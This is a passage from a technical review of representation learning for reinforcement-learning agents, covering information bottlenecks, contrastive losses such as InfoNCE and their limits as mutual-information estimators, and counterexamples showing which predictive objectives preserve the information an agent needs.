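The example illustrates a more general objection to likelihood, which gives every observed bit the same weight. In his lecture slides, *Probabilistic Representation Learning*, Huszár notes that maximum likelihood trains a model to match the data, while people judge a representation by how useful it is. He also points out that losses of the kind used for pretraining usually have many minima, some of which give bad representations, so good results depend partly on luck and on the biases of the network and the training method.

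Huszár also presents a case in which prediction provably works. Suppose two parts of the data, x₁ and x₂, are related only through a hidden variable Y. Someone's eyes and mouth might be independent once one knows the person's age, gender and ethnicity. The best average prediction of x₂ from x₁ is then:

E[x₂ | x₁] = Σ over k of E[x₂ | Y = k] × P(Y = k | x₁)

If the averages E[x₂ | Y = k] differ enough that this equation can be inverted, the probabilities of Y are a linear function of the prediction. For example, suppose the next camera image has an average brightness of 0.2 in one room and 0.8 in another. If a robot predicts a brightness of 0.65, its prediction implies a probability of 0.75 that it is in the bright room. A model that predicts the next image well from the past therefore also encodes where the robot is.

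This theorem covers everything that connects the past and the future. In the three-bit example, that connection consists of A and B, so a model that predicts perfectly has to represent both. The theorem explains why prediction can recover a useful hidden variable without labels for it, but it doesn't show how to select the useful part when the representation is too small to hold everything.

The usual reply to Huszár's objection is that nobody can tell which bits an encoder should drop when its future tasks are unknown. Rakelly and colleagues allow an encoder to merge two states only if the best policy behaves the same in both, and that depends on the task. A second task might reward the agent for naming B. If the two tasks are equally likely, an agent whose one-bit encoder keeps B is right 75% of the time, and one whose encoder keeps A is right 70%. Keeping A is better only if the task that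 rewards naming A has a probability above about 56%. Ranking bits by predictability is therefore a sensible default when nothing is known about the task, since reliable information allows better decisions in whichever task uses it, but it is a poor choice when the designer knows what the agent will have to do.

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate how much the best policy for a single task reveals about the environment. They assume that the agent sees the full state, that all possible transition probabilities are equally likely beforehand, and that the reward depends only on the state and isn't the same in every state. In an environment with n states and m actions, learning which deterministic policy is optimal then provides exactly n log₂ m bits about the environment.

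With n states and m actions, there are mⁿ deterministic policies that choose an action from the current state alone. Swapping the labels of two actions in a state turns an environment where one policy is optimal into an environment where another is, so each policy is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. Ties between optimal policies have probability zero. Learning the optimal policy therefore narrows the possible environments to a fraction 1/mⁿ, which provides n log₂ m bits of information about the environment. The result is the same for average, discounted and finite-horizon rewards, apart from a minor condition on single-step tasks.

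With ten states and four actions, the optimal policy reveals 20 bits about the environment, whereas a perfect next-state predictor has to get all 360 independent transition probabilities right. For a single known reward, most of what a predictor learns is thus unnecessary for acting well. But finding the best policy may take much more information than storing it, and the calculation measures knowledge of the environment's rules, not what z retains from the history. It also assumes that the actions are interchangeable a priori, which is false if the designer knows that the "forward" action usually moves a robot forward. Harwood and colleagues haven't yet extended the result to policies that are only nearly optimal, to agents with memory or to partial observability.

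Their paper also describes earlier work on agents that can achieve a wide range of goals. One can extract an approximate description of the whole environment from such an agent's behaviour. This supports the reply to Huszár's objection, because the information an agent needs grows with the range of tasks it has to handle, up to roughly what a full predictor would learn.

### PI-SAC: the bottleneck in a reinforcement-learning agent

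In 2020, Lee, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Predictive Information Accelerates Learning in RL*, added a bottleneck to Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that learns a policy and a Q-function from stored experience. They called the result PI-SAC. Its extra objective, in which c is the price, is to minimise:

c × I(z; past | future) − I(z; future)

The first term penalizes only the bits about the past that the future doesn't share. With the default c = 0.01, this is equivalent to the original bottleneck objective with β = 101, so the penalty on memory was small. The "past" consisted of three camera images and the actions the agent was about to take, and the "future" consisted of the next three images and rewards. Lee and colleagues estimated I(z; future) with a contrastive loss equivalent to InfoNCE.

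The policy used the output of an image encoder trained by both SAC and the bottleneck objective, rather than the compressed z, so the compression penalty affected the policy only indirectly. A version that used z directly did well on most tasks but less well on those with more complicated dynamics.

Lee and colleagues tested the agent on simulated robots from the DeepMind Control Suite, where scores go up to 1,000. The baselines were CURL, which uses a contrastive loss on two crops of the same images, DrQ, which randomly shifts the images, and SLAC, which learns a latent model. These are the average scores after 100,000 steps:

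| Task | PI-SAC | CURL | DrQ | SLAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in Cup Catch | 933 | 769 | 913 | 756 |
| Cartpole Swingup | 816 | 582 | 759 | 305 |
| Cheetah Run | 460 | 299 | 344 | 344 |
| Finger Spin | 957 | 767 | 901 | 859 |
| Reacher Easy | 758 | 538 | 601 | 305 |
| Walker Walk | 514 | 403 | 612 | 541 |

PI-SAC had the highest average on five of the six tasks, but scores varied widely between runs. On Reacher Easy, for instance, PI-SAC scored 758 ± 167 and DrQ scored 601 ± 213. The systems also differed in network size and other details, so we can't tell from the table how much of the gain came from the bottleneck.

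Experiments that varied only c are more informative. The researchers estimated that in Cheetah Run with c = 0, z kept about 1,400 bits about the past that the future didn't share. It kept about 9 bits with c = 0.01, which gave the best agent, and almost none with c = 1. Prediction without a compression penalty therefore stored large amounts of irrelevant detail. Some compression made learning faster and more stable, but too much made it worse.

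Lee and colleagues also trained the encoder on one task, froze it, and trained a new agent on another task with the same robot. Compression helped considerably when the second task was harder, such as walking after learning to stand, and less when it was easier. But training the whole agent from scratch on the second task was still more efficient than reusing the frozen encoder, so the result is better evidence for compression than for transferring encoders between tasks.

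Later agents haven't always kept the price. Ni and colleagues' 2024 algorithm, for example, has none.

Lee and colleagues tested PI-SAC on Reacher, a task in which a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. When they trained it without random image shifts, it did little better than plain SAC. To see why, they trained a separate network to reconstruct future images from z. The reconstructions showed the target in the right place but not the arm. Like bit B, the target changes only between episodes, while the arm's pose changes constantly and determines which action is best.

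The cause in this case was the contrastive loss, not limited capacity. The loss only required z to hold information that distinguishes the true future from futures taken from other examples, and the target's position was enough. When Lee and colleagues randomly shifted the images by up to four pixels, z captured both the arm and the target.

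## Contrastive objectives: what they estimate and what they preserve

An encoder can do well on a contrastive loss and still drop something the agent needs, as PI-SAC's encoder did with the robot arm. Contrastive losses estimate mutual information badly, so the usual justification for them, that they maximise the mutual information between z and the future, is weak. However, a perfectly trained contrastive encoder is predictively sufficient, which can be shown from the scores a perfect model would give.

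### Contrastive predictive coding

*Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018) introduced InfoNCE as part of an alternative to predicting observations directly. An image can contain thousands of bits, while a label for one of 1,024 categories contains only 10. A model that has to reproduce every pixel may use its capacity to model relationships within the image and ignore the context.

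In their method, one network turns each observation o into a vector e(o). A recurrent network reads these vectors in order and summarises them in a context vector, which corresponds to z. For each number of steps ahead, k, the model learns a matrix Wₖ and uses it to score candidate observations:

f(o, z) = exp( e(o) · Wₖ z )

During training, the model scores N candidates. One is the observation that occurred k steps later, and the others are decoys picked at random from the data. The model's probability that a candidate is the true observation is that candidate's score divided by the sum of all N scores. The InfoNCE loss is the average negative log of the probability the model gives the true observation. Researchers call the scoring function a critic, but it is unrelated to an agent's value function.

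Van den Oord and colleagues first tested the method on speech. They froze the network and trained a linear classifier on its outputs to identify which of 41 speech sounds was being spoken. The classifier was right 64.6% of the time, compared with 27.6% for an untrained network and 74.6% for a network trained on the labels. Accuracy was highest when the network was trained to predict 12 steps of 10 milliseconds each. With only two steps it was 28.5%, hardly better than without training, probably because sound changes so little in 20 milliseconds that local detail is enough to identify the right continuation.

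Van den Oord and colleagues also added the loss to a reinforcement-learning agent in five 3D environments, predicting up to 30 steps ahead. After a billion frames, the agent did significantly better in four of them. The loss made no difference in the fifth, a game of laser tag, which they suspect is because the game requires no memory. The loss leaves out the actions taken between the current step and the predicted one, which doesn't matter for speech but can matter for an agent.

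### The bound on mutual information

*A Mutual Information Perspective on Combining Sample-Wise and Feature-Wise Contrastive Learning* (2026) uses the loss to bound how much information z and the candidates give about which candidate is the true observation. Suppose the true observation is in a random slot U among the N candidates. Before seeing z and the candidates, the uncertainty about U is log₂ N bits. If the model's average loss is L bits, the uncertainty after seeing them is at most L, so they provide at least log₂ N − L bits about U.

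The candidates alone provide none of these bits, because without z the true observation looks like any other. The information must come from the connection between z and the true observation, so it can't exceed their mutual information:

log₂ N − L ≤ I(U; z, candidates) ≤ I(z; o′)

Mutual information is therefore at least log₂ N minus the loss. The original derivation relied on an approximation, and *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) gave the first exact proof.

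For example, suppose the agent's next room is one of four, all equally likely, and z reveals which. The mutual information is then 2 bits. With two candidates, the decoy shows the same room as the true observation a quarter of the time. When that happens, the model has to guess and its loss is 1 bit; otherwise its loss is zero. The average loss is 0.25 bits, so the estimate is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 bits.

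With four candidates there are three decoys. The probability that none of them shows the true room is 27/64, that exactly one does is also 27/64, that exactly two do is 9/64, and that all three do is 1/64. The losses in these cases are 0, 1, 1.58 and 2 bits, so the average loss is 0.68 bits.

| Candidates | Highest possible estimate, log₂ N | Lowest achievable loss | Estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
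| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.68 | 1.32 | 2 |
| 64 | 6 | 4.03 | 1.97 | 2 |

### Why the loss is a poor measure of information

The InfoNCE estimate can't exceed log₂ N, the information needed to identify which of N slots holds the true observation. It is too low even when log₂ N exceeds the mutual information. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues, 2025) proves that InfoNCE is a tight bound on a different quantity, a generalisation of the Jensen–Shannon divergence to N candidates. This quantity is how much one can learn about the slot, and for any finite N it is below the mutual information unless both are zero.

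Ryu and colleagues also give a formula for how far the estimate falls below the true value. When the true value is 2 bits, the formula limits the estimate to about 1.19 bits with four candidates and 1.93 with 64. These limits are too low, because the estimate reaches 1.32 and 1.97 bits in the four-room example. The researchers' main conclusion, that the estimate stays below the true value, still holds because both figures are under 2.

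Their correction adds "none of the candidates" as a possible answer to the multiple-choice question. InfoNCE scores are only meaningful relative to each other, so doubling all of them changes nothing. The added answer has a fixed score, which makes the absolute size of the other scores matter, so one can calculate the mutual information from them. In tests with 2 to 10 bits of information between artificial variables, images or text embeddings, the corrected version's estimates were closer to the true values than those of other estimators. It was also better at predicting which proteins interact.

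The correction to InfoNCE didn't produce better representations, however. Ryu and colleagues trained an image network without labels on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small pictures, then fitted a linear classifier to its output. The classifier was right 65.98% of the time with InfoNCE and 65.74% with the correction.

No method can reliably certify a large amount of mutual information from samples without assumptions about the data. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves that if a procedure computes a lower bound from N samples and is right at least 99% of the time for every distribution, the bound will almost always be at most 2 ln N + 5 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With a million samples, the limit is about 47 bits. The limit exists because N samples with no repeats could come from a distribution with a few times N² possible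 outcomes or from one with infinitely many, and a cautious bound has to allow for the smaller number.

McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating the mutual information without a guaranteed bound. Their method trains one model to predict the target without the context and another to predict it with the context, then subtracts the second model's log loss from the first's. In a test where the true value was 153 bits and each training batch contained 128 samples, this method gave 150 bits, while InfoNCE gave 7, which is log₂ 128. They also used the method to estimate that pairs of related news articles share about 120 bits. A guaranteed lower bound of that size would need around 10¹⁷ pairs.

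The model without context has the same loss for every z, so ordinary log loss is enough to compare encoders if the forecasting model is good. *MaxIM* (2026), which trains language models to update a summary as they read, uses log-likelihood for this reason and because InfoNCE would quickly reach its ceiling on text.

### Information and usefulness

Some researchers doubted early on that contrastive methods succeed because they maximise information. Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (*On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, 2019) split images of handwritten digits into top and bottom halves and trained encoders to maximise an estimate of the information between the halves. They tested how well a linear classifier could identify the digit from the representation of the top half.

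In one experiment, Tschannen and colleagues used invertible encoders, whose input can always be reconstructed from the output. These encoders lose no information, so the true mutual information stayed constant throughout training, but its estimate and the classifier's accuracy both rose. They also trained an invertible encoder to make the classifier's job hard, which produced representations that were worse than raw pixels even though they contained all the information. They point out that a losslessly compressed image file similarly contains the whole picture, but a linear classifier can't do much with it.

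They also found that a larger, more flexible critic gave a tighter bound but a worse representation. A linear classifier trained on that representation barely beat the 85% accuracy it gets from the pixels, while simple critics led to clearly better accuracy. At the same value of the bound, a convolutional encoder produced a much better representation than a fully connected one. These experiments used a small task and measured only what a linear classifier can read from the representation.

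Tschannen and colleagues' experiments are evidence that the amount of information alone doesn't explain the success of contrastive training, but they don't show that contrastive training loses information.

### The density-ratio argument

To see what a contrastive encoder has to keep, consider the best possible critic. The probability that slot i holds the true observation is proportional to p(oᵢ | z) multiplied by p(oⱼ) for each of the other slots. Dividing by the product of p(o) over all slots leaves p(oᵢ | z) / p(oᵢ). The best critic is therefore:

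f*(o, z) = c(z) × p(o | z) / p(o)

Here c(z) can be any positive function of z, because it appears in every candidate's score and cancels. As with Contrastive UCB, multiplying each score by the probability of that observation as a decoy and rescaling recovers the full forecast:

p(o | z) = p(o) f*(o, z) / Σ over o″ of p(o″) f*(o″, z)

The number of candidates doesn't appear in either formula, so a perfect critic trained with two candidates contains the same forecast as one trained with a million, even though using two candidates limits the information estimate to at most 1 bit. *A Statistical Theory of Contrastive Learning via Approximate Sufficient Statistics* (2025) proves a similar result for a wider family of contrastive losses.

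For an agent, the critic must also see the action. If an encoder and critic together match the lowest loss that any critic with access to the full history could achieve, their scores are proportional to p(o′ | h, a) / p(o′), and rescaling removes the unknown factor. The best forecast can then be calculated from z and a alone, so z is predictively sufficient. This holds for two or more candidates, as long as every possible observation sometimes appears as a decoy. In practice, observations that rarely appear as decoys are also a problem, as the error bound for Contrastive UCB showed.

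In the four-room example with two candidates, an encoder that keeps both bits has a loss of 0.25. An encoder that keeps only one bit, which narrows the next room down to two, has a loss of 0.5. Keeping the second bit therefore lowers the loss even though the estimate can't exceed 1 bit.

The argument also explains why Ryu and colleagues' correction didn't improve representations. The correction only determines c(z), which doesn't affect the forecast. But the argument doesn't cover rewards or the recursive update, so a contrastive encoder needs both as much as one trained on log loss does.

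### Too few decoys, or decoys that are too easy

With enough possible observations, the contrastive loss can be close to its minimum while z lacks important information. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely rooms instead of four, and an encoder drops one of the ten bits that identify the next room. The log loss rises by 1 bit. With two candidates, the contrastive loss rises by only 0.001 bits, because the decoy is rarely the one room that the encoder confuses with the true one. With 64 candidates, it rises by 0.06 bits.

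The contrastive loss can therefore be very close to its minimum while the excess log loss is 1 bit, a level at which Suwandi's planning bound gives no guarantee. Adding decoys helps, but slowly, and training batches take a lot of compute.

*Simpler, Faster, Stronger* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2021) shows how this affects training. The update to the network depends on the probability the model gives to the wrong candidates. As the estimate approaches log N, this probability and the update both approach zero, and rounding errors in the low-precision arithmetic used for deep learning then outweigh what is left. The paper's alternative loss, FlatNCE, leaves the true observation out of the denominator, so the weights on the wrong candidates always add up to 1 and the most confusing ones get the largest weights. FlatNCE did better than InfoNCE on two standard image datasets.

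The choice of decoys can matter as much as their number. In speech experiments by van den Oord and colleagues, decoys came from recordings by a mixture of speakers, and accuracy on speech sounds fell from 64.6% to 57.3% when decoys from the current recording were excluded. A model can rule out most of the remaining decoys by voice, without using the words. Accuracy was 64.6% when the decoys came only from other recordings by the same speaker, and 65.2% when they came only from the same recording.

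PI-SAC probably had this problem on the Reacher task. A perfect critic would have needed the arm's position to rule out decoys that show the target in the same place. But if such decoys are rare, knowing the arm's position hardly lowers the loss once z contains the target.

### Critics that can't express the ratio

The density-ratio argument assumes that the critic can represent the best scores, which many critics can't do. A common design scales both vectors to length 1 and divides their inner product by a constant called the temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the highest possible score is e⁴, or about 55, times the lowest. With 64 candidates, the model can give the true one a probability of at most 46%, even if z identifies it with certainty. No encoder can reach the loss that the argument requires, so the proof doesn't apply.

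In Tschannen and colleagues' experiments, however, the simple critics led to better representations than the flexible one. A simple critic can only use information that z encodes in a simple form, which is also the form a linear classifier needs. Choosing a simple critic weakens the guarantee that z keeps all the predictive information, but makes z easier to use.

### Decoys that share the context

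Decoys from the same episode as the true observation resemble it more than they would by chance. Sordoni, Dziri and colleagues (2021) show in *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* that the best critic is then proportional to p(o′ | z, x) / p(o′ | x), where x is whatever the decoys share with the true observation's history. The loss therefore rewards only information that x doesn't already provide, so the encoder can drop x.

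This can be an advantage. In the earlier example with room for only one bit, the encoder kept bit B, which never changes during an episode, and dropped bit A, which the agent needed. If all decoys come from the same episode, B is the same in every candidate and can't help pick the right one, so the encoder keeps A. *Contrastive Representations for Temporal Reasoning* (2025) uses this effect. Its method takes several pairs from each trajectory, so some decoys are other moments from the same trajectory, and the representation concentrates on what changes over time. In the puzzle game Sokoban, that means the movable blocks rather than the walls.

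But some constant facts matter, such as a goal that an agent sees only once, at the start of the episode. This training would give the agent no incentive to remember it. The information estimate also becomes unreliable, because it can exceed the true mutual information if the candidates aren't independent, as Tschannen and colleagues show.

Sordoni and colleagues propose combining both types of decoy. One loss trains the encoder to pick out the true future among random decoys, using only recent observations. Another uses the whole history and decoys that the recent observations make plausible, so the encoder has to find older facts that distinguish the true future, such as the colour of a light it saw several steps ago. The information in the two parts adds up to the total, and each part has a limit of log₂ N bits, so the sum can reach 2 log₂ N. Plausible decoys are hard to generate, but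 they can be approximated by giving more weight to the random decoys that best fit the recent observations. The combined method gave better image representations and dialogue generation than a single loss.

### Contrastive World Models

*Contrastive World Models* (Li, 2026) tests whether a contrastive loss can replace pixel prediction in Dreamer, an agent that learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on episodes simulated with that model. Dreamer computes its state from the previous state, the action and the new observation. Two losses train this state to reconstruct the current image and predict the reward, and a third keeps the state predicted before the new observation close to the state computed after it.

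Li replaces the network that reconstructs the image with a contrastive loss and keeps the other two losses. The contrastive loss trains the agent to use its current state and next few actions to identify patches of the true future image among patches from other sequences in the training batch. The use of patches follows *Learning deep representations by mutual information estimation and maximization* (2018), which found that maximising information about an entire input is often not enough for a useful representation, and that maximising the average information about its parts works better. The agent thus has reward prediction, a recursive update and a contrastive version of observation prediction, which correspond to the most demanding condition in Ni and colleagues' chain.

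Li compared the agent with Dreamer and with a version that uses latent prediction without decoys, in which the state predicts the output of a slowly updated copy of the encoder. The three agents were otherwise the same. Each trained for a million steps on three simulated robots from the DeepMind Control Suite, with three runs per task, in three visual settings:

- **Plain background:** all three agents ended up with similar scores.
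- **Coloured balls moving in the background:** the contrastive agent matched or beat Dreamer on two of the three tasks, with the largest gain on a running cheetah. The latent-prediction agent barely improved on any task.
- **Natural video in the background:** the contrastive agent did much better than both others on every task. Dreamer made little progress.

Each training step was also considerably faster without the reconstruction network. The study is small and uses an older architecture, as Li acknowledges. Its results also conflict with an earlier test by Dreamer's developers, in which a contrastive version did worse than pixel reconstruction on most tasks.

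Li attributes the advantage to the state only having to predict the future, without reproducing the background. That would explain it if the background were pure noise, but frames of natural video resemble the ones before them. The background is therefore partly predictable, and it differs between the true future and decoys from other sequences, so a perfectly trained contrastive encoder would have to keep it. Training tended to produce the robustness here, but the experiments don't show whether it came from the patches, the critic or the limited capacity of the state.

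Li's critic also gives an action the same effect on a candidate's score in every state, which matters for control. It multiplies a matrix by a vector that lists the state and the actions side by side, so the logarithm of each score is a contribution from the state plus a contribution from the actions. Suppose a switch reverses a robot's steering, and the behaviour policy steers left and right equally often whichever way the switch is set. The next image depends on the switch and the action together, but neither alone helps predict it. This critic can't use the switch to tell the true image from the decoys, so the contrastive loss doesn't reward the encoder for keeping information about it. A critic that combined the state and the actions in a small network before scoring the candidates wouldn't have this problem.

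## Counterexamples and frozen-encoder experiments

Li's critic received the action but couldn't combine it with the state. Some training objectives leave out the action, and others predict the action instead of the next observation. Rakelly and colleagues asked which of these objectives are safe, meaning that every encoder that maximises the objective keeps enough information for an agent to learn the best policy. Only one of the three they studied is safe. They proved the other two unsafe with tiny counterexamples, then looked for the same failures in two simple video games.

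### Three objectives

Rakelly and colleagues assume that the agent sees the full state s, so the encoder compresses the current state and not a history. If z is the representation of the current state and z′ that of the next, the objectives to maximise are:

- **Forward information**, I(z′; z, a): how much the current representation and the action reveal about the next representation.
- **State-only information**, I(z′; z): the same quantity without the action.
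- **Inverse information**, I(a; z′ | z): how much the next representation reveals about the action, given the current one.

Contrastive predictive coding, from van den Oord and colleagues, uses state-only information. Training a network to predict which action led from one image to the next maximises inverse information.

Maximizing forward information, H(z′) − H(z′ | z, a), is similar to latent prediction but rules out collapse. Latent prediction on its own only reduces the second term. A constant encoder makes both terms zero, which gives the lowest possible forward information.

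### Why forward information is sufficient

Because z comes from s and z′ from s′, and processing can't add information, two inequalities hold:

I(z′; z, a) ≤ I(s′; z, a) ≤ I(s′; s, a)

An encoder that keeps the whole state makes all three quantities equal, so every encoder that maximises forward information must also make them equal. Because the second and third are equal, z and a predict the next state as well as s and a do, which makes z predictively sufficient. In an MDP, this extends to all later states and their rewards, so two states with the same z have the same Q-values under any policy and for any reward that depends only on the state.

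The proof requires data that include every action in every state, and it fails if the reward depends on the action, as in the earlier example of naming a coin toss. The encoder also has to keep all predictable information, even if it is irrelevant, although Rakelly and colleagues conjecture that no smaller representation would suffice for every policy.

### Leaving out the action

The counterexample for state-only information has four states, s₀ to s₃, and only s₂ gives a reward. From s₀, left leads to s₁ and right leads to s₂, and from s₃ the directions are reversed. From both s₁ and s₂, one action leads to s₀ and the other to s₃. The behaviour policy chooses each action half the time.

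If the encoder keeps all four states apart, the next state has an entropy of 2 bits. Knowing the current state narrows it down to two equally likely possibilities, so the state-only information is 1 bit. If the encoder instead merges s₀ and s₃, the next representation is the merged state half the time and s₁ or s₂ a quarter of the time each, which gives an entropy of 1.5 bits. The merged state is followed by s₁ or s₂ with equal probability, while s₁ and s₂ are always followed by the merged state. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so the state-only information is still 1 bit.

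| Encoder | State-only information | Forward information | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps all four states apart | 1 bit | 2 bits | 1.0 |
| Merges s₀ and s₃ | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.5 |

Merging s₀ and s₃ does not worsen the state-only objective, but the agent can no longer tell them apart, and it must go right in s₀ and left in s₃. Rakelly and colleagues ran value iteration, a standard planning algorithm, on the merged states and got half the best possible return.

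A better policy exists for the merged states. An agent that always takes the action leading to s₀ when in s₁ or s₂ can then go right and earn the reward every time. But in a model built from the merged states, all actions have the same value, so value iteration does not favor this policy.

The tie between the two encoders also depends on the behaviour policy choosing both actions equally often. If the policy goes right 70% of the time, merging s₀ and s₃ reduces the state-only information by at most about 0.12 bits. Uniformly random actions give good coverage, but they remove the only clue that an encoder without access to the actions could use.

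### Predicting the action

Rakelly and colleagues illustrate the counterexample for inverse information with a car approaching a traffic light that is red or green. The car can stop or go. Stopping at red and going at green lead to high-reward states, and the other two combinations lead to low-reward states. Suppose the encoder merges the two approach states, so that z doesn't contain the colour. The next state still shows whether the car stopped, so the action is perfectly predictable from the two representations and the inverse information is at its maximum. But the agent has to treat both colours alike, and again gets 0.5 instead of 1.0.

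Forward information would penalise this encoder because the car's next state differs between stopping at red and stopping at green, and the merged z does not determine which next state will follow.

Requiring z to predict the current state's reward doesn't help, because the two approach states have the same reward. An information state has to meet a stronger condition, which is to predict the expected reward for each action. Stopping has a different expected reward at red than at green, so an encoder that meets this condition has to keep the colour, unless the reward arrives a step later.

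Later theory shows that action prediction can recover useful information in some cases. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) reviews results for models that predict an action from two states several steps apart. In environments with finitely many states, these models can recover the part of the state that the agent controls and ignore a background that changes by itself. Models that predict from adjacent states can fail to distinguish different controllable states. Even the multi-step version can fail if the controllable part moves in cycles, and one proposed remedy is to add latent forward prediction. Recovering the controllable part still wouldn't be enough for the car, because the car doesn't control the light.

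### The catcher experiments

In the game *catcher*, the agent moves a paddle left or right to catch a piece of fruit falling from the top of the screen. It gets a positive reward for catching the fruit and a negative one for missing it, and either outcome ends the episode. In a second version, *catcher-grip*, the paddle is a gripper that must be open to catch the fruit.

Rakelly and colleagues collected 50,000 transitions with a uniformly random policy, which was enough to cover these small games. They trained an encoder with each objective to turn a 64 × 64 image into 256 numbers. For forward and state-only information they used contrastive losses, and for inverse information they trained a network to predict the action. They then froze each encoder and trained a Soft Actor-Critic agent on its output, with five random seeds per experiment.

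An encoder that copies the whole image also maximises inverse information, so the researchers added an information bottleneck to that objective, with the penalty set so that action prediction got no worse. The experiment therefore tests a compact encoder that satisfies the objective, not every encoder that does. The state-only encoder lost information without this penalty.

In *catcher*, the inverse encoder lost the fruit's position, which doesn't help predict the action because the agent doesn't control the fruit. A network trained to predict the fruit's position from z had a high error, and the agent learned more slowly and ended up with a lower return. Retraining the encoder on data from an expert policy didn't fix this.

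In *catcher-grip*, the state-only encoder didn't capture whether the gripper was open or closed. Actions open and close the gripper, so the current image doesn't help predict its next state unless the encoder is also given the action. Predictions of the gripper's state from z were about as accurate as chance. At best, the agent could move under the fruit and open or close the gripper at random. The forward encoder captured both the fruit and the gripper, and its agents did at least as well as agents trained end to end from reward.

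The researchers then replaced the plain background with ten coloured circles, drawn anew at every step. The inverse encoder now failed in both games, and the state-only encoder still failed in *catcher-grip*. The gap between these encoders and the forward encoder grew. Agents trained end to end did poorly in both games.

The circles were independent from step to step, so encoding them did not help forward prediction. In another test on *catcher*, the circles bounced around the screen, which made them predictable. Forward information still gave a useful representation, probably because 256 numbers could encode both the circles and the fruit. Rakelly and colleagues expect that a more complex background could leave too little capacity to encode the fruit.

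Freezing the encoder prevents reinforcement learning from restoring information that the encoder's own objective failed to preserve. If the agent could update the encoder, training on reward might lead it to keep information about the fruit, and a good score would not show which objective was responsible. The tests of reading the fruit and the gripper from z are evidence that the bad encoders had lost this information, not just stored it in a form the agent couldn't use. In a further test, the researchers trained a network to output the best Q-values from z. Its average error was about the same for good and bad encoders, but the bad encoders still led to worse policies, perhaps because small errors in a few states changed the agent's choices. Q-value error is therefore a poor substitute for measuring how well the agent acts.

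Two toy games can't show how often these failures occur in realistic tasks. Random play covers the games almost completely, the current image contains nearly everything relevant, and the researchers designed the gripper to expose the weakness of state-only information. Rakelly and colleagues acknowledge that an unsafe objective can work well on standard benchmarks. The experiments also don't test forward prediction on long tasks, where an encoder has to remember earlier observations.

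### Learning from videos without actions

Videos are much easier to collect than recordings of an agent's actions, but, as Kim notes, they often don't show which action caused a change. An encoder trained on video alone therefore can't use forward or inverse information.

Misra, Saran and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning*, studied when such training still works. Their theory covers block MDPs, in which every image reveals a hidden state from a finite set. The encoder learns from videos, and the researchers then freeze it and run reinforcement learning on its output. They analysed two objectives:

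- **Forward prediction:** predict a frame some steps ahead from z, without the actions in between.
- **Temporal contrast:** decide whether two frames come from the same video, a given number of steps apart, or from different videos.

Both provably recover the hidden states, up to their labels, if four conditions hold:

1. The videos cover every reachable state.
2. The people in the videos don't base their actions on visual noise.
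3. The candidate models include a correct one.
4. Any two hidden states lead to different distributions of later frames in the videos.

The number of videos needed grows polynomially, and the number of practice episodes needed afterwards doesn't depend on how many candidate encoders there are. This is a big advantage if practice episodes are hard to collect.

Rakelly and colleagues' counterexample doesn't contradict this result, because their four-state environment fails the fourth condition. In it, s₀ and s₃ lead to the same distribution of states at every future step. Most navigation tasks meet the condition, because some places can be reached from one state but not from another.

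Background that changes predictably is a problem in this theory, unlike independent noise in each frame. Misra and colleagues give the example of a screen showing many identical mazes, one controlled by the agent and the rest by other players. Without the actions, an encoder can't identify the agent's maze, so it has to encode all of them.

Their proof uses d bits, one of which the agent controls. The others flip with probability 1/3 at each step. The people in the videos choose actions at random so that the agent's bit also flips with probability 1/3. The videos then have the same statistics whichever bit the agent controls, so more videos don't help. For a tolerated loss ε, any encoder with at most 2^(1/(4ε) − 1) possible outputs loses more than ε in some environment of this type. For ε = 0.01, this is about 17 million outputs. Given action labels, an agent can solve the same environments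 with a polynomial number of samples.

The exponential number of outputs doesn't require much memory. Distinguishing about 17 million outputs takes only 24 bits, which a list of 50 numbers can easily hold, so the theorem doesn't rule out an encoder that keeps every predictable bit. But the learning algorithm in this analysis treats each output as a separate state, so it needs a lot of practice when there are very many outputs.

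Misra and colleagues also compared how the two objectives handle a background. In a small example, the agent's state and the background are one bit each, and both flip at every step of the videos. Each frame shows both bits and m noisy copies that are right 80% of the time, of which l copy the background and the rest copy the state. The encoder can keep only one of the two bits. Temporal contrast has the same loss for either choice, however small l is, because both bits are equally useful for identifying a false pair. For forward prediction, they calculate an excess loss of 1 + 0.28l bits for keeping the state and 1 + 0.28(m − l) bits for keeping the background. Forward prediction therefore keeps the state when fewer than half of the copies are of the background.

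This calculation holds only if the model forecasts each part of the frame separately. The best joint forecast would exploit the tendency of all copies of a bit to agree, and would have an excess loss of exactly 1 bit whichever bit the encoder dropped. Forward prediction with an unrestricted model would then, like temporal contrast, not favor one bit over another. But Misra and colleagues trained on squared error, which scores each pixel separately, so the example probably describes what their networks learned fairly well.

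The experiments used a grid world, in which an agent looks for a key, and two versions of the 3D shooting game ViZDoom. The researchers added a background of ten coloured diamonds that started in random places and then moved predictably. Without the diamonds, both objectives led to successful agents. With them, temporal contrast failed completely, and images reconstructed from its representations showed the diamonds but not the relevant parts of the game. Forward prediction still worked, though much less well in the grid world, and it got worse as the diamonds became larger or more numerous. When the diamonds changed at random in every frame, the agents' performance fell only slightly.

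The best encoder in all these tests was ACRO, which has access to the actions and learns to predict them from pairs of frames several steps apart. It ignored the diamonds because they don't help predict actions. The inverse encoder in *catcher* failed to encode the fruit for the same reason, yet ACRO must have kept the key and the monsters, which the agent doesn't control either. A likely explanation is that some of the training data came from trained agents. If an agent walks towards the key, the key's position helps predict its actions, especially when the second frame is too far ahead to reveal the actions.

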